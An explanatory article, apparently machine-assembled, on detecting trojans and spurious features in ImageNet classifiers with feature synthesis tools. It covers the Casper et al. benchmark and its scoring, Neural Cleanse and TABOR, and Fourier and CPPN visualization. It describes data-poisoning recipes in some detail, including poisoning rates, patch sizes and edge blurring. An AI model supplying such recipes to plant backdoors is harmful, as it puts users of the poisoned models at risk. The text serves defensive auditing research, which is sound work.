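# Feature synthesis tools for finding trojans and flaws in large image classifiers

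## What trojans, spurious features and feature synthesis are

Feature synthesis means constructing images that make a neural network respond in a chosen way. Researchers first used it to see what the parts of a network respond to. Some now use it to look for faults, which are learned associations that the network's owner would not want, whether someone planted them or they arose in ordinary training. Much of this work concerns image classifiers. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) reports that research on planted faults has also studied image classifiers more than any other system.

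### An ImageNet classifier

ImageNet is a large collection of hand-labelled photographs. Its standard version covers 1,000 categories, such as cicada, hummingbird, ladle and fire engine, with 1.2 million labelled images for training and 50,000 for validation. The organizers also released 100,000 unlabelled images for testing.

A classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers. At the usual size of 224 × 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, that makes 150,528 numbers. Successive layers of simple units, called neurons, transform them: each neuron takes a weighted sum of values from the layer before and passes on a result, its activation. The last layer produces one score per class, the logit. For class k the logit is

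zₖ = Σⱼ wₖⱼ φⱼ(x) + bₖ

where φⱼ(x) is the activation of neuron j in the second-to-last layer for the image x, and the weights w and the constant b come from training. ResNet-50, a common network of this kind, has 2,048 neurons in that layer. A function called the softmax then turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) treats a logit as the amount of evidence for its class, and the softmax output as how likely the class is given all the evidence. The model labels an image with the class that has the highest probability. Its accuracy is the share of images not seen in training that it labels correctly. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) compared ImageNet models with accuracies from about 57%, for networks hardened against adversarial manipulation,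 to almost 90%.

### Trojans and spurious features

A trojan, or backdoor, is an association that someone deliberately implants in a model so that it gives a chosen wrong output when a certain feature is present. The feature is the trigger and the wrong label is the target class. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to make a network classify any image containing a fork as a cicada. They took training photographs that happened to contain a fork, changed their labels to "cicada", and trained a network further on the altered data. The attack success rate, which is the share of images carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the target class, was only 30.8%.

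An attacker wants a trojan to have a high success rate and go unnoticed. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) includes both goals in its definition, which requires the trigger to work and performance on clean inputs to stay about the same. The second condition makes trojans a security problem. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a face recognition model that identifies anyone as Bill Gates when a specific symbol is in the picture, but can behave normally when the symbol is absent.

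A spurious feature is one that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. Neuhaus and colleagues found that 15% of ImageNet's training images of hummingbirds show a bird feeder and another 15% show part of one. Classifiers trained on those images learn to associate the feeder with the label. Four ImageNet models labelled pictures of feeders without birds as "hummingbird". They did the same with pictures of bees on a feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

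Trojans and spurious features work in a similar way, since in both a feature raises the logit of a class it shouldn't. They can also be measured similarly. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) defines a "spurious score" using inputs that lack the spurious signal and that the model assigns to a class other than the one associated with it. The score is how often adding the signal makes the model switch to the associated class, which is nearly the same as the attack success rate used for trojans.

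Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that without assumptions about what natural images look like, a planted trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. They pasted hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats, which were still correctly labelled, and the trained model then leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared on something else. They also point to triggers that nobody planted. For example, adding a tennis ball to an unrelated picture pulls ImageNet classifiers towards the label "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) supports their conclusion with small trigger patches that work on downloaded models whose training data no one had poisoned. According to *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), only a few studies have treated poisoning as a problem of spurious correlation, although defences against either might work against the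 other.

The differences matter a good deal for testing tools, though. Whoever implants a trojan knows the trigger and can check whether a guess is right, but nobody has a complete list of an ordinary model's faults to check against. A spurious feature usually has a reason behind it (people photograph hummingbirds at feeders), so someone who knows the subject may guess it without any tool. A trojan can link unrelated things, such as forks and cicadas, which makes it harder to guess. But implanted associations also tend to be unusually strong, and Casper and colleagues concede that finding them may therefore be much easier than real debugging.

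### Test sets and saliency maps

A test score only measures how a model behaves on the images in the test set. Suppose a trojan's trigger is a smiley emoji pasted into a photograph. Ordinary validation photographs don't contain that patch, so the score would be the same whether the patch worked on every image or on none.

The fork is a less clear-cut case, because forks do appear in ImageNet photographs. Casper and colleagues relabelled roughly 1 training image in 1,500. If forks were equally common among the 50,000 validation images, about 33 would contain one, and at a success rate of 30.8% the network would classify about ten of those as cicadas. Ten errors would lower accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, and an auditor would have to look through thousands of ordinary mistakes to notice that these ten images all contained forks.

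Spurious features can be even harder to detect from a test score. Relying on the feeder may even raise the score, because hummingbirds also sit at feeders in the test set. Neuhaus and colleagues expect such faults to come to light only after deployment.

Saliency methods, also called feature attribution, are the usual next resort. They mark which parts of an image influenced the model's output, typically as a heatmap. However, the auditor must supply the image, and if it doesn't contain a fork, the heatmap can't mark one. Adebayo and colleagues tested this situation with models they had trained to rely on a signal such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. When the signal was unknown and absent from the inspected inputs, the explanation methods could not conclusively separate the faulty models from sound ones. In a study with 200 participants, people who had not been warned of a possible spurious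 signal did not detect the model's reliance on it with any of the methods. Among those who had been warned, only one method helped, and only for visible signals. That method tests the model's sensitivity to a concept the user names in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how general these findings are and argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown spurious correlations.

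Casper and colleagues tested 16 saliency methods on an easier task, using images that already contained the trigger patch. They measured how well each method's heatmap matched the patch's true location. Most methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector, which outlines shapes without using the model. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn and records how the output changes, beat it consistently. Most of these tools therefore have problems beyond needing an image that contains the trigger.

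Some faults escape both checks even though they affect every image. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) describe a bug that swaps the colour channels of each picture before it reaches the network. Because the network trains on the miscoloured pictures, accuracy scores and heatmaps may give little sign of the bug. When Nguyen et al. trained a classifier on such pictures, the images they synthesized from it also had swapped colours.

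### Synthesizing an image

One could instead search a large collection for the images to which a neuron responds most. Nguyen and colleagues list the drawbacks: the telling image may not be in the collection, and if a neuron responds to a bird on a branch, the photograph does not settle whether the bird or the branch is responsible. Synthesis starts from the model. In its general form, activation maximization, it is an optimization problem over images:

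x* = arg maxₓ [a(x) − R(x)]

Here a(x) is the response of interest, R(x) is a penalty on undesirable images, and x* is the image that best balances the two. The response can be the activation of a single neuron, a channel (a group of neurons that apply the same weights at every position in the image) or a class output. Someone looking for a trojan would choose the output for the suspected target class.

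The usual way to solve the problem is gradient ascent. The program starts from random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel value would alter a and R, shifts every pixel a little in the direction that improves the balance, and repeats:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ ∂a/∂x − ε₂ ∂R/∂x

with ε₁ and ε₂ as step sizes. This resembles ordinary training, except that the network's weights stay fixed and the image changes.

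The choice of a, the quantity being maximized, affects what the image shows. An image that maximizes the logit for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the logit for "impala" too, since the two antelopes look alike, so it may not show what is particular to the class. Maximizing the softmax probability should favor distinguishing features, though Olah and colleagues got better-looking images from logits. They observe that the easiest way to raise one class's probability is often to lower the logits of the other classes.

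If R is left out, the result is usually noise. Nguyen and colleagues maximized a classifier's "bell pepper" output with no penalty and got fine-grained static that the network labelled "bell pepper" but no person would recognize. Almost none of the possible settings of an image's 150,528 numbers look like photographs, and training on photographs does little to constrain how the network responds to the rest. Small changes to very many pixels can add up to a large activation. Olah and colleagues trace part of the pattern to the network's architecture, since layers that move across the image in steps of several pixels or pool neighbouring values leave a checkerboard in the gradient, but they do not claim a full explanation. The static is closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the model's label changes.

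The network responds to the static, so the picture is accurate in that sense, but it does not help a person looking for a fork. R addresses this problem. A common penalty is total variation, which grows with the difference between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth images. Other methods require the image to still work after small shifts and rotations, or restrict x to pictures that a trained image generator can produce.

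All of these are priors, that is, assumptions made beforehand about what the answer looks like. The probability of an image x given a class y is proportional to p(x) · p(y|x), where p(x) says how plausible the image is in itself and p(y|x) is the classifier's output. Taking logarithms gives

log p(x|y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x) + constant

which has the form of the objective above, with a(x) = log p(y|x) and R(x) = −log p(x). Nguyen and colleagues use this reading to interpret the older methods. Penalizing the squared size of the pixel values amounts to a bell-curve prior centred on a blank image. Leaving R out is an assumption as well, namely that all images are equally likely, static included.

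The restrictions an auditor chooses affect which triggers the search is likely to find. A smoothness penalty counts against triggers with crisp edges. A limit on trigger size rules out a trigger that is the style of the whole image, and a generator trained on photographs favours triggers that resemble photographs. Olah and colleagues describe a spectrum in which weak restrictions avoid misleading correlations but give images unlike those found in real use, while strong ones give realistic images that may mislead. Nguyen and colleagues warn that under strong restrictions one cannot tell whether a feature in the image came from the network or from the prior.

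Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) formalize the trade-off between strong activation and natural appearance in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. Among all distributions of images whose average activation reaches a set level, they take the one closest to the distribution p(x) of natural images. The solution is proportional to p(x) · exp(β a(x)), where a(x) is the feature's activation on image x and β grows with the required level. A large β gives images that activate the feature strongly but look less natural, while a β near zero gives ordinary photographs that reveal little about the feature. Their method draws samples from this distribution, whereas activation maximization searches for its peak, which need not look like a typical sample.

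### Detection, identification and judgement

In practice, synthesized images are useful if they help a person find the flaw. An image can be vivid and activate the right neuron without doing so. Trojans make this usefulness measurable because the flaw is already known, so Casper and colleagues built a benchmark of 12 trojans. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of this kind as a basic sanity check, since not all real bugs are likely to resemble trojans.

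Finding a flaw can mean detecting it or identifying it. Wang's slides for *Neural Cleanse* separate the question of whether a network is infected from the questions of which label is the target and what the trigger is. Detection means deciding that a model is faulty, and a single suspicious number might be enough for that, without a picture. Identification means naming the trigger. In the 12-trojan benchmark, the researchers pointed each tool at the known target class and asked people to pick the trigger from eight options, so a correct answer counts as identification. It doesn't show whether the same person would have suspected the model with 1,000 classes to consider and no hint that anything was wrong.

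The images alone cannot show whether a flaw matters. Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful only if it alone can trigger the class when the real object is absent. People also rely on context, and a classifier that is slightly more confident it sees a hummingbird because of the feeder may do no damage. Adebayo and colleagues hold that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately takes domain expertise. A radiologist can easily tell that a hospital tag on an X-ray of a hand has no clinical bearing on the patient's age, but a lay auditor might be unsure about other markings on a scan. The tennis ball is a hard case even for an expert. If a photograph shows a dog with a ball and the model answers "tennis ball", whether the label is wrong depends on whether the user is counting dogs or looking for the ball.

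## How trojans were implanted in an ImageNet classifier and how discovery was scored

Casper and colleagues implanted all their trojans in a single network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They used data poisoning, altering some training examples so that the network would learn an unwanted association from them. They then fine-tuned the network (trained it further) for two epochs, or passes over the training set.

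For each trojan, they drew the target class, and the source class if there was one, at random from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They chose the triggers themselves, picking visually varied things that most people would recognize. The random draw explains odd pairs such as a clownfish trigger with albatross as the target class.

### Three poisoning recipes

For a patch trojan, the researchers pasted a small picture, such as a smiley emoji, into a training photograph and changed the photograph's label to the target class, such as "bullfrog". The patch was 64 × 64 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, about 8% of the area. They randomly varied its colours and position and added noise to each pixel. They also blurred its edges. Without the blurring, the network could have learned to associate any sharp-edged square with "bullfrog", and a tool that produced a smiley face would have misidentified the trigger.

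A style trojan responds to the look of the whole image. Style transfer repaints a photograph in the colours and textures of a second picture while keeping the photograph's layout, using a trained network to measure both style and layout. The researchers used it to make, for instance, jellybean versions of photographs, which they then relabelled. Casper told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, in a 2023 interview that the style sometimes obliterated most of what was recognizable in a photograph and sometimes hardly changed it. The team tuned the procedure to work acceptably on average.

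For natural-feature trojans, the researchers changed only the photographs' labels, as with the forks and cicadas. They chose objects that are not themselves ImageNet classes, used a pretrained object detector to find images containing them, and set the detector's threshold to get the number of images they wanted. They consider these trojans perhaps the most realistic of the three types, because any network trained on ImageNet learns to associate forks with something, normally food.

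The poisoning rate was 1 in every 3,000 training images (roughly 400 of the 1.2 million) for each patch or style trojan, and about 1 in 1,500 (roughly 800) for each natural-feature trojan. The 12 trojans in the benchmark together used about 6,400 images, or half a percent of the training set. The poisoned images were a much larger share of their target classes. An average class has 1,200 training images, so adding 400 photographs with an emoji would make them a quarter of everything labelled "bullfrog", and adding 800 photographs with forks would make them 40% of everything labelled "cicada".

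Four of the eight patch and style trojans are universal and the other four are class-universal. The green star, for example, should make the network classify a wallet as an orangutan but have no effect on a teapot. If the researchers had only added stars to wallets, the network could have fitted the data by associating any star with "orangutan". So for every wallet with a star that they labeled "orangutan", they also added a star to a photograph from another class and kept its correct label. A star is then strong evidence for "orangutan" only when it is on a wallet. The researchers wanted trojans of this kind because some failures of real networks come from new combinations of features rather than any one feature.

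The paper gives no separate poisoning rate for the class-universal trojans. If the rate of 1 in 3,000 is again a fraction of the whole training set, about 400 of the roughly 1,200 wallet photographs had a star and the wrong label.

### The 12 trojans

The researchers measured the attack success rates on validation images.

| Trigger | Type | Acts on | Target class | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
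| Smiley emoji | Patch | Any image | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any image | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | Wallet | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolf | Goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | Any image | Vizsla | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any image | Ice cream | 100% |
| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy bank | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | Style | Ladle | Capuchin | 82.0% |
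| Fork | Natural feature | Any image | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural feature | Any image | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Natural feature | Any image | Cellphone | 37.2% |
| Donut | Natural feature | Any image | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

The natural-feature trojans are much weaker than the rest, although the researchers used twice as many images for each. Casper told Filan that this was because objects such as forks vary in shape, position and orientation, and because the detector made mistakes. Those mistakes may have weakened the association between forks and the new label, since some images relabelled in training would have contained no fork. They may also have lowered the measured success rate if the researchers used the detector to choose the validation images, since some of the trojan's apparent failures would be pictures without a fork.

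Each class-universal rate is based on only 50 images, the number of photographs per class in ImageNet's validation set. The 82.0% for wood grain means the network labelled 41 of the 50 ladle photographs as capuchins. The table also doesn't show how often these triggers change the label of images outside the source class, which makes it hard to tell how well the balancing worked.

Accuracy on clean validation images fell by 2.9 percentage points, a net increase of 1,450 errors on 50,000 images. Casper and colleagues reported a drop of less than 2 points in another version of the paper. The network also contained four more natural-feature trojans, which they kept secret for a later competition, so the drop may reflect 16 trojans rather than 12. Anyone who knew the original network's accuracy might notice a drop of this size, and a real attacker would want a smaller one. The drop matters less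 for the experiment, because nobody in it had to decide whether the network was faulty.

### The survey

The researchers tested nine feature synthesis tools, seven from earlier work and two of their own. With each tool, they made 100 images per trojan and kept the ten that scored best on the tool's objective. This selection requires no knowledge of the trigger.

They then prepared ten surveys, one for each of the nine tools and a tenth that drew on all of them. Each survey went to a separate group of 100 people, because someone who had seen a clear fork from one tool might recognize it in a blurry image from another. The 1,000 participants were English-speaking adults who do paid tasks on an online platform. Each survey had 13 questions, one for each of the 12 trojans and an attention check with an unmistakable image. The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who failed the check.

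For each question, participants saw the ten images, were told that algorithms had made them, and chose which of eight options they brought to mind. The options were pictures for the patch and style trojans and words for the natural-feature trojans. To make the questions moderately difficult, the researchers chose wrong options that resembled the trigger in colour or meaning, but some questions still look much easier than others. A hint of metal prongs would probably be enough to pick "fork" over car, oven, refrigerator, bowl, laptop, faucet and stapler. The "donut" question looks harder because the alternatives were muffin, cake, baguette, cupcake, danish, pie and croissant, and a round brown pastry could be several of those.

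The recognition rate p is the share of a group that picks the true trigger. For n people its standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

which is largest at p = 0.5. With n = 100 that gives 0.05, the upper bound the researchers state for each combination of tool and trojan. If they did not replace the people who failed the attention check, the groups were slightly smaller and the bound is slightly higher. At the chance level of 12.5% the standard error is 0.033, so a rate needs to reach about 19% before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. There are 120 such rates, and a few would get that far even if everyone guessed.

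Each tool's overall score is its average over the 12 trojans. The best average, 49%, came from the survey that combined all the tools. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the rules of the later competition, made this the score to beat. An average can hide a complete failure on one type of trojan. For example, a tool would score 71% if it let people identify all eight patch and natural-feature triggers every time but they had to guess at random on the four style triggers.

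### Answers from CLIP

Surveys are expensive, so the researchers also tried having a model answer the questions. CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. It converts pictures and texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and a picture's embedding should lie close to that of a fitting description. For a synthesized image with embedding v and options with embeddings o₁ to o₈, CLIP's confidence in option i is

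cᵢ = exp(τ cos(v, oᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(τ cos(v, oⱼ))

where cos measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction and τ is a fixed constant. This is the softmax again, applied to eight options instead of 1,000 classes.

The score is CLIP's confidence in the correct option, averaged over the ten images. For two tools that visualize neurons inside the network, each of the ten images shows a different neuron, so the researchers counted only the image that CLIP classified with the most confidence.

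This score is not quite comparable to a recognition rate. If CLIP assigned 30% to the correct option and 10% to each of the other seven on all ten images, its top choice would be correct, but its score would be only 0.30. People also saw the ten images together and could combine hints from them, while CLIP rated each image separately. Some of the difference between people and CLIP could therefore come from the scoring. People did better and more consistently, and the researchers recommend human trials as the standard until automated scoring improves.

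### Correcting for guesses

The 49% includes lucky guesses. Suppose a share k of the participants recognize the trigger and everyone else picks one of the eight options at random. Then

p = k + (1 − k)/8

and therefore

k = (p − 0.125)/0.875

For p = 0.49, k = 0.365/0.875, or about 0.42. By this estimate, people recognized the trigger in 42% of answers and guessed correctly in another 7%.

However, the formula assumes that people who don't recognize the trigger choose each option equally often, and the results contradict that. Any rate below 12.5% gives a negative k, which is impossible. In five of the 120 combinations, nobody chose the right option. If 100 people guess uniformly, the probability of that is 0.875¹⁰⁰, or roughly 1 in 600,000, so the images must have led people to choose wrong answers.

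Images can also lead people to the right answer by accident. TABOR, a tool meant to reconstruct a trigger by optimization, produced what Casper and colleagues describe as essentially random noise. Yet 45% of the people shown its images picked the right option for the jellybean trojan, which the formula would convert to k = 0.37. The researchers suspect that, for at least some of the style trojans, people who had to choose an option picked the one the noise happened to resemble most. One could test this by showing another group images that TABOR made from a clean reference model and counting how often they picked jellybeans. The study had no such control group, so the corrected figure of 42% is only a rough guide.

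### Objections to the design

Filan asked why the team chose trojans rather than testing whether a tool helps people predict a model's abilities or its performance on unfamiliar data. Casper thought those would make interesting benchmarks too, but said that trojans, besides providing a known answer, let researchers choose any trigger they like, and that finding them resembles practical debugging. The team used only triggers that people can see, which Casper said was for convenience. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, because pasted patches and drastic style changes differ from the features likely to cause trouble in practice.

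A more serious concern is that the tools got help an auditor would not have. Casper, in *Practical Diagnostic Tools for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), separates a permissive version of the task, in which the user has images containing the trigger, from a stringent version without them. The feature synthesis tests are stringent, but the researchers still gave every tool the correct target class. For the class-universal trojans, most of the tools also worked on photographs from the correct source class. For the style trojans, the researchers relaxed TABOR's limits on the size of the trigger, which an auditor would think to do only if they suspected a style trojan. Without these hints, an auditor who made ten images for every class would have 10,000 to look through, and a search for class-universal trojans would have to consider 999,000 pairs of source and target classes.

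Participants also chose from a list of eight options that included the correct answer. Casper and colleagues used multiple choice to keep the scoring objective, but they acknowledge that it can make a failed method look successful. A participant could choose "fork" because an image looks more like a fork than a stapler, even if it doesn't look much like a fork. An auditor would have no such list and would have to think of "fork" unaided.

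However, the participants knew nothing about how the tools work, which probably lowered their scores. In one example Casper gave Filan, a tool's images for the fork trojan showed something like a pile of spaghetti in front of grey stripes, and participants answered "bowl". Casper, who knows that stripes often excite feature detectors in these networks, would probably have noticed that the background looked like the tines of a fork. Casper therefore considers the results a "probable floor". That seems fair as a claim about the viewers' skill, although the colleagues Casper had quizzed informally got only about two in four right. It is less convincing as a claim about auditing in general, because an auditor would not have the hints or the options.

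Filan also doubted that one should expect synthesis to find trojans. He gave the example of a network that learned "dog" mostly from pictures of dogs, but also from a few pictures of his face. Since dogs are the usual reason for the network to answer "dog", it would be a little strange if a tool produced the face. Casper liked the point and added that searches of this kind are rarely exhaustive. The benchmark is easier for the tools than Filan's example, since poisoned images make up a quarter or more of some target classes. Still, a tool that produces a perfect cicada for the class "cicada" gets no credit, even though it has correctly shown what the network responds to. Casper and colleagues accept that it is unclear how strongly a failure on their benchmark counts against a tool.

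Implanted associations are unusually strong, but some were still hard to find. The style trojans work on 82% to 100% of images, yet no tool reliably helped people find them. In their report on the later competition, Casper and colleagues suggest that these triggers may be too hard for crowdworkers to interpret, in which case the low scores would be due as much to the triggers as to the tools. Seeing how closely the poisoned photographs resemble jellybeans or wood grain would help in judging this, but Filan searched for examples in 2023 and found none. Casper had withheld the poisoning code because it would have revealed which object detector the team used, and so helped competitors guess the secret triggers.

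The feature synthesis scores come from one network and 12 trojans. In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2021) tested seven explanation methods on 36 trojaned models, with triggers that differed in colour, shape, texture, location and size. That variety makes it easier to tell whether a result depends on a particular trigger or network. In the survey that combined all nine tools, recognition rates ranged from 4% to 96% depending on the trojan. If we treat the 12 trojans as a sample of those the researchers might have implanted, the standard error of the 49% average is about ten percentage points, compared with less than 1.5 from the choice of participants (assuming their answers are independent). A different set of 12 trojans could easily reverse the ranking of two tools whose averages are a few points apart.

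## Optimizing pixels: trigger inversion, activation maximization and adversarial patches

Six of the nine tools in the benchmark build an image without a generator trained on photographs. One, TABOR, tries to reconstruct a trigger from its effect on the network. Four are versions of feature visualization. The sixth makes adversarial patches, small images that change a classifier's answer when placed in a scene. Without a generator to keep the images natural, these tools rely on simpler assumptions about size and smoothness, and some of the 12 triggers fit those assumptions poorly.

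### Trigger inversion

TABOR extends Neural Cleanse, the earlier method of Wang and colleagues. In both methods, a trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which holds a colour for every pixel of the image, and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Putting the trigger on a photograph x gives

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

multiplying pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 1, the pattern hides the photograph. Where it is 0, the photograph stays as it was, and values in between mix the two. A real pasted patch needs only zeros and ones, but gradient methods require a mask that can change gradually.

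Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest trigger that sends clean photographs to a suspected target class t:

minimize over m and Δ:  Σₓ ℓ(f(x′), t) + λ Σᵢⱼ mᵢⱼ

The first sum runs over the photographs, and ℓ is the classification loss, which is low when the classifier f gives t a high probability. The second sum is the total opacity of the mask, and λ is its weight in the objective. At every step, the program pastes the current trigger onto some photographs, computes the gradient of the objective, and adjusts m and Δ. It also adjusts λ so that the trigger shrinks while still working on more than 99% of the photographs.

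An auditor who doesn't know the target class runs this search for every class and compares the results. If a class has a trojan, a few pixels should be enough to reach it from any photograph, so its trigger should be unusually small. For a trigger of size s, Wang and colleagues compute an anomaly index,

|s − median| / (1.4826 · MAD)

where the median is that of all the classes' trigger sizes and MAD is the median distance from it. They flag a class if its trigger is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. The full search could take up to 17 days on face recognition models that distinguish 2,622 people, so they stopped the search early for most classes. With the target class given, the benchmark needed only the search for that class.

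The recovered trigger need not look like the implanted one. At the optimum, making a mask pixel slightly more opaque must reduce the loss at the same rate as it increases the penalty, which is λ. Once the photographs reach t with high confidence, adding pixels barely reduces the loss, so the penalty removes them even if they belong to the real trigger. For a 576-pixel square implanted in a face recognition model, Wang and colleagues recovered a mask in the right place with a total opacity of 171, or 30% of the original size. For a 3,481-pixel square that other researchers had implanted by a different technique, they recovered a mask of 311, or 9% of the original size, that looked different and lay elsewhere in the image. At the same ratios, the benchmark's 4,096-pixel smiley patch would shrink to between 370 and 1,200 pixels. All the recovered triggers worked on more than 97.5% of images,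 about as well as the originals or slightly better, so a high success rate doesn't show that a person would recognize the recovered trigger.

### TABOR's added penalties

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, ran this kind of search, without a size penalty, on a clean and a trojaned classifier of traffic signs and examined its mistakes. Some of the false triggers were scattered specks and others were very large. Some covered the sign itself, which changes the label for an uninteresting reason. Even when the search found the real trigger, it sometimes added irrelevant pixels around it. Guo and colleagues wrote a penalty against each of these faults and added all four to the classification loss:

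R₁ = λ₁ E(m) + λ₂ E(Δ′)

R₂ = λ₃ s(m) + λ₄ s(Δ′)

R₃ = λ₅ ℓ(f((1 − m) · x), y)

R₄ = λ₆ ℓ(f(m · Δ), t)

R₁ penalizes size. E is the elastic net, which adds the sum of an array's absolute values to the square root of its summed squares, and Δ′ = (1 − m) · Δ is the part of the pattern that the mask hides. R₂ penalizes scatter, using the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

s(m) = Σᵢⱼ (mᵢ,ⱼ − mᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² + Σᵢⱼ (mᵢ,ⱼ − mᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)²

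R₃ blanks out the region under the trigger and requires the classifier to give the rest of the photograph its true label y, which penalizes triggers that cover the main object. R₄ places the trigger alone on a black background and requires the classifier to output t, which discourages pixels that contribute nothing to that result. The six weights start small. The program raises them whenever the trigger's success rate reaches a set threshold and lowers them otherwise.

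These penalties encode what Guo and colleagues expected of an attacker, namely a geometric shape or common symbol in a corner of the image. They tested the method on networks trained on 50 ImageNet classes and measured recall, the share of the true trigger's area that the recovered mask covers. At 60 × 60 pixels, close to the size of the benchmark's patches, the results depended heavily on the trigger:

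| Trigger, 60 × 60 pixels | Recall, Neural Cleanse | Recall, TABOR |
|---|---|---|
| Black square, top left | 4.3% | 93.2% |
| Black square, bottom right | 2.6% | 93.1% |
| Firefox logo, top right | 8.2% | 11.8% |
| Firefox logo, bottom left | 8.1% | 14.7% |

TABOR recovered most of a plain square but little of a logo of the same size. A smiley or a clownfish is more like the logo than the square. Recall fell for larger triggers, to 41–44% for squares and about 10% for logos at 100 × 100 pixels. When Guo and colleagues implanted two trojans with the same target class, neither method recovered more than one trigger at first. After they retrained the network to ignore the recovered trigger, TABOR found the second one in the traffic-sign network but not in the ImageNet network.

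Neural Cleanse and TABOR both favour small local triggers because they penalize each opaque pixel, and TABOR also penalizes the edges of the mask. Casper and colleagues first reproduced TABOR's results on small triggers and then tuned its settings for their own trojans, so a faulty implementation is unlikely to explain the noise it produced. For class-universal trojans, R₄ may even penalize the correct trigger, because it rewards triggers that the classifier labels "orangutan" when they appear alone, while the green star should work only on a wallet.

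Style trojans break the assumption of a local trigger altogether. For these, Casper and colleagues used a uniform mask and relaxed the penalties so that the trigger could cover the whole image. If the mask has the same value c everywhere, the formula becomes

x′ = (1 − c) · x + c · Δ

which lays one fixed, semi-transparent picture over every photograph. Style transfer does something else: it repaints each photograph along its own outlines, so the change at a given pixel depends on what the photograph shows there. No single Δ can reproduce that. An overlay of jellybean texture might still set off the trojan, but the search has no particular reason to prefer it to static. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, identify the same weakness in inversion methods generally, which assume a static pattern of pixels and fail to detect models whose trigger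 is a change of style.

### Fourier and CPPN images

Feature visualization uses no photograph as a background. The whole image is free to change, and the objective is a logit or the activation of a neuron:

maximize over θ:  average over τ of a(τ(x(θ)))

Here θ is the set of numbers that define the image x, τ is a small random transformation, and a is the chosen response. The choice of numbers for θ is called the parameterization. If θ is the raw pixel values, the search tends to produce an image that looks like static. The benchmark used two other parameterizations.

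The Fourier version treats a picture as a sum of waves. Slow waves carry broad areas of light and colour, while fast ones carry edges and grain. The program stores the strength and phase of each wave and optimizes those numbers instead of the pixels. Any image is still possible, but the route to it changes. Write the picture as x = Bz, where z contains the wave coefficients and B turns them into pixels. If g is the gradient of the response with respect to the pixels, one step of gradient ascent on z changes the picture by

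ε B Bᵀ g

instead of ε g. Now suppose B scales each wave by one over its frequency, roughly as wave strengths fall off in natural photographs. Then B Bᵀ divides each wave's share of the gradient by the square of its frequency, so a wave ten times as fast grows a hundred times more slowly. Static builds up late, after the broad shapes. The program makes a similar correction for colour, because the red, green and blue values of real photographs tend to rise and fall together.

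It is unclear whether optimizing in Fourier space acts as a prior or only reaches the same image faster. *Feature Visualization* offers evidence for both. Images optimized directly in pixels keep improving slowly as the number of steps grows exponentially, which suggests that a long enough search might produce the same image. But with every other restriction removed, optimizing in Fourier space still produces fewer fine-grained patterns, which suggests that it acts as a prior.

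Random transformations are the other defence against static. The recipe in *Feature Visualization* runs for 2,560 steps, each of which pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to five degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 and removes the padding. A pattern that works only when exactly aligned with the network's pixel grid loses its effect under these changes, while a wing or a stripe keeps most of its effect. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses the same combination of Fourier coefficients and random transformations, with 1,000 steps. It also describes MACO, a later refinement that holds the strengths of the waves at those of natural images and optimizes only the phases.

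CPPN stands for compositional pattern-producing network. It is a small network that takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour:

(column, row) → CPPN → (red, green, blue)

Running the CPPN at every pixel position produces a picture. The search adjusts the CPPN's weights by passing the gradient from the classifier back through the picture. Unlike the generators in other tools, the CPPN isn't trained on photographs beforehand. As *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) explains, it restricts the search because neighbouring pixels must have somewhat similar colours. Changing one weight alters much of the picture, so large forms appear first and details follow. Deeper CPPNs can draw finer details, so a shallow one might be unable to draw a trigger that consists mostly of fine texture, such as elephant skin, even if that texture would raise the logit most.

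Feature visualization should suit style triggers better than a mask does, since it can fill the whole image with one texture. Class-universal trojans are harder for it because it doesn't start from photographs of the source class. To set off the green-star trojan, it would have to generate both a wallet and a star. The standard code also failed at times, returning grey images when the researchers visualized inner neurons.

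### The target logit and inner neurons

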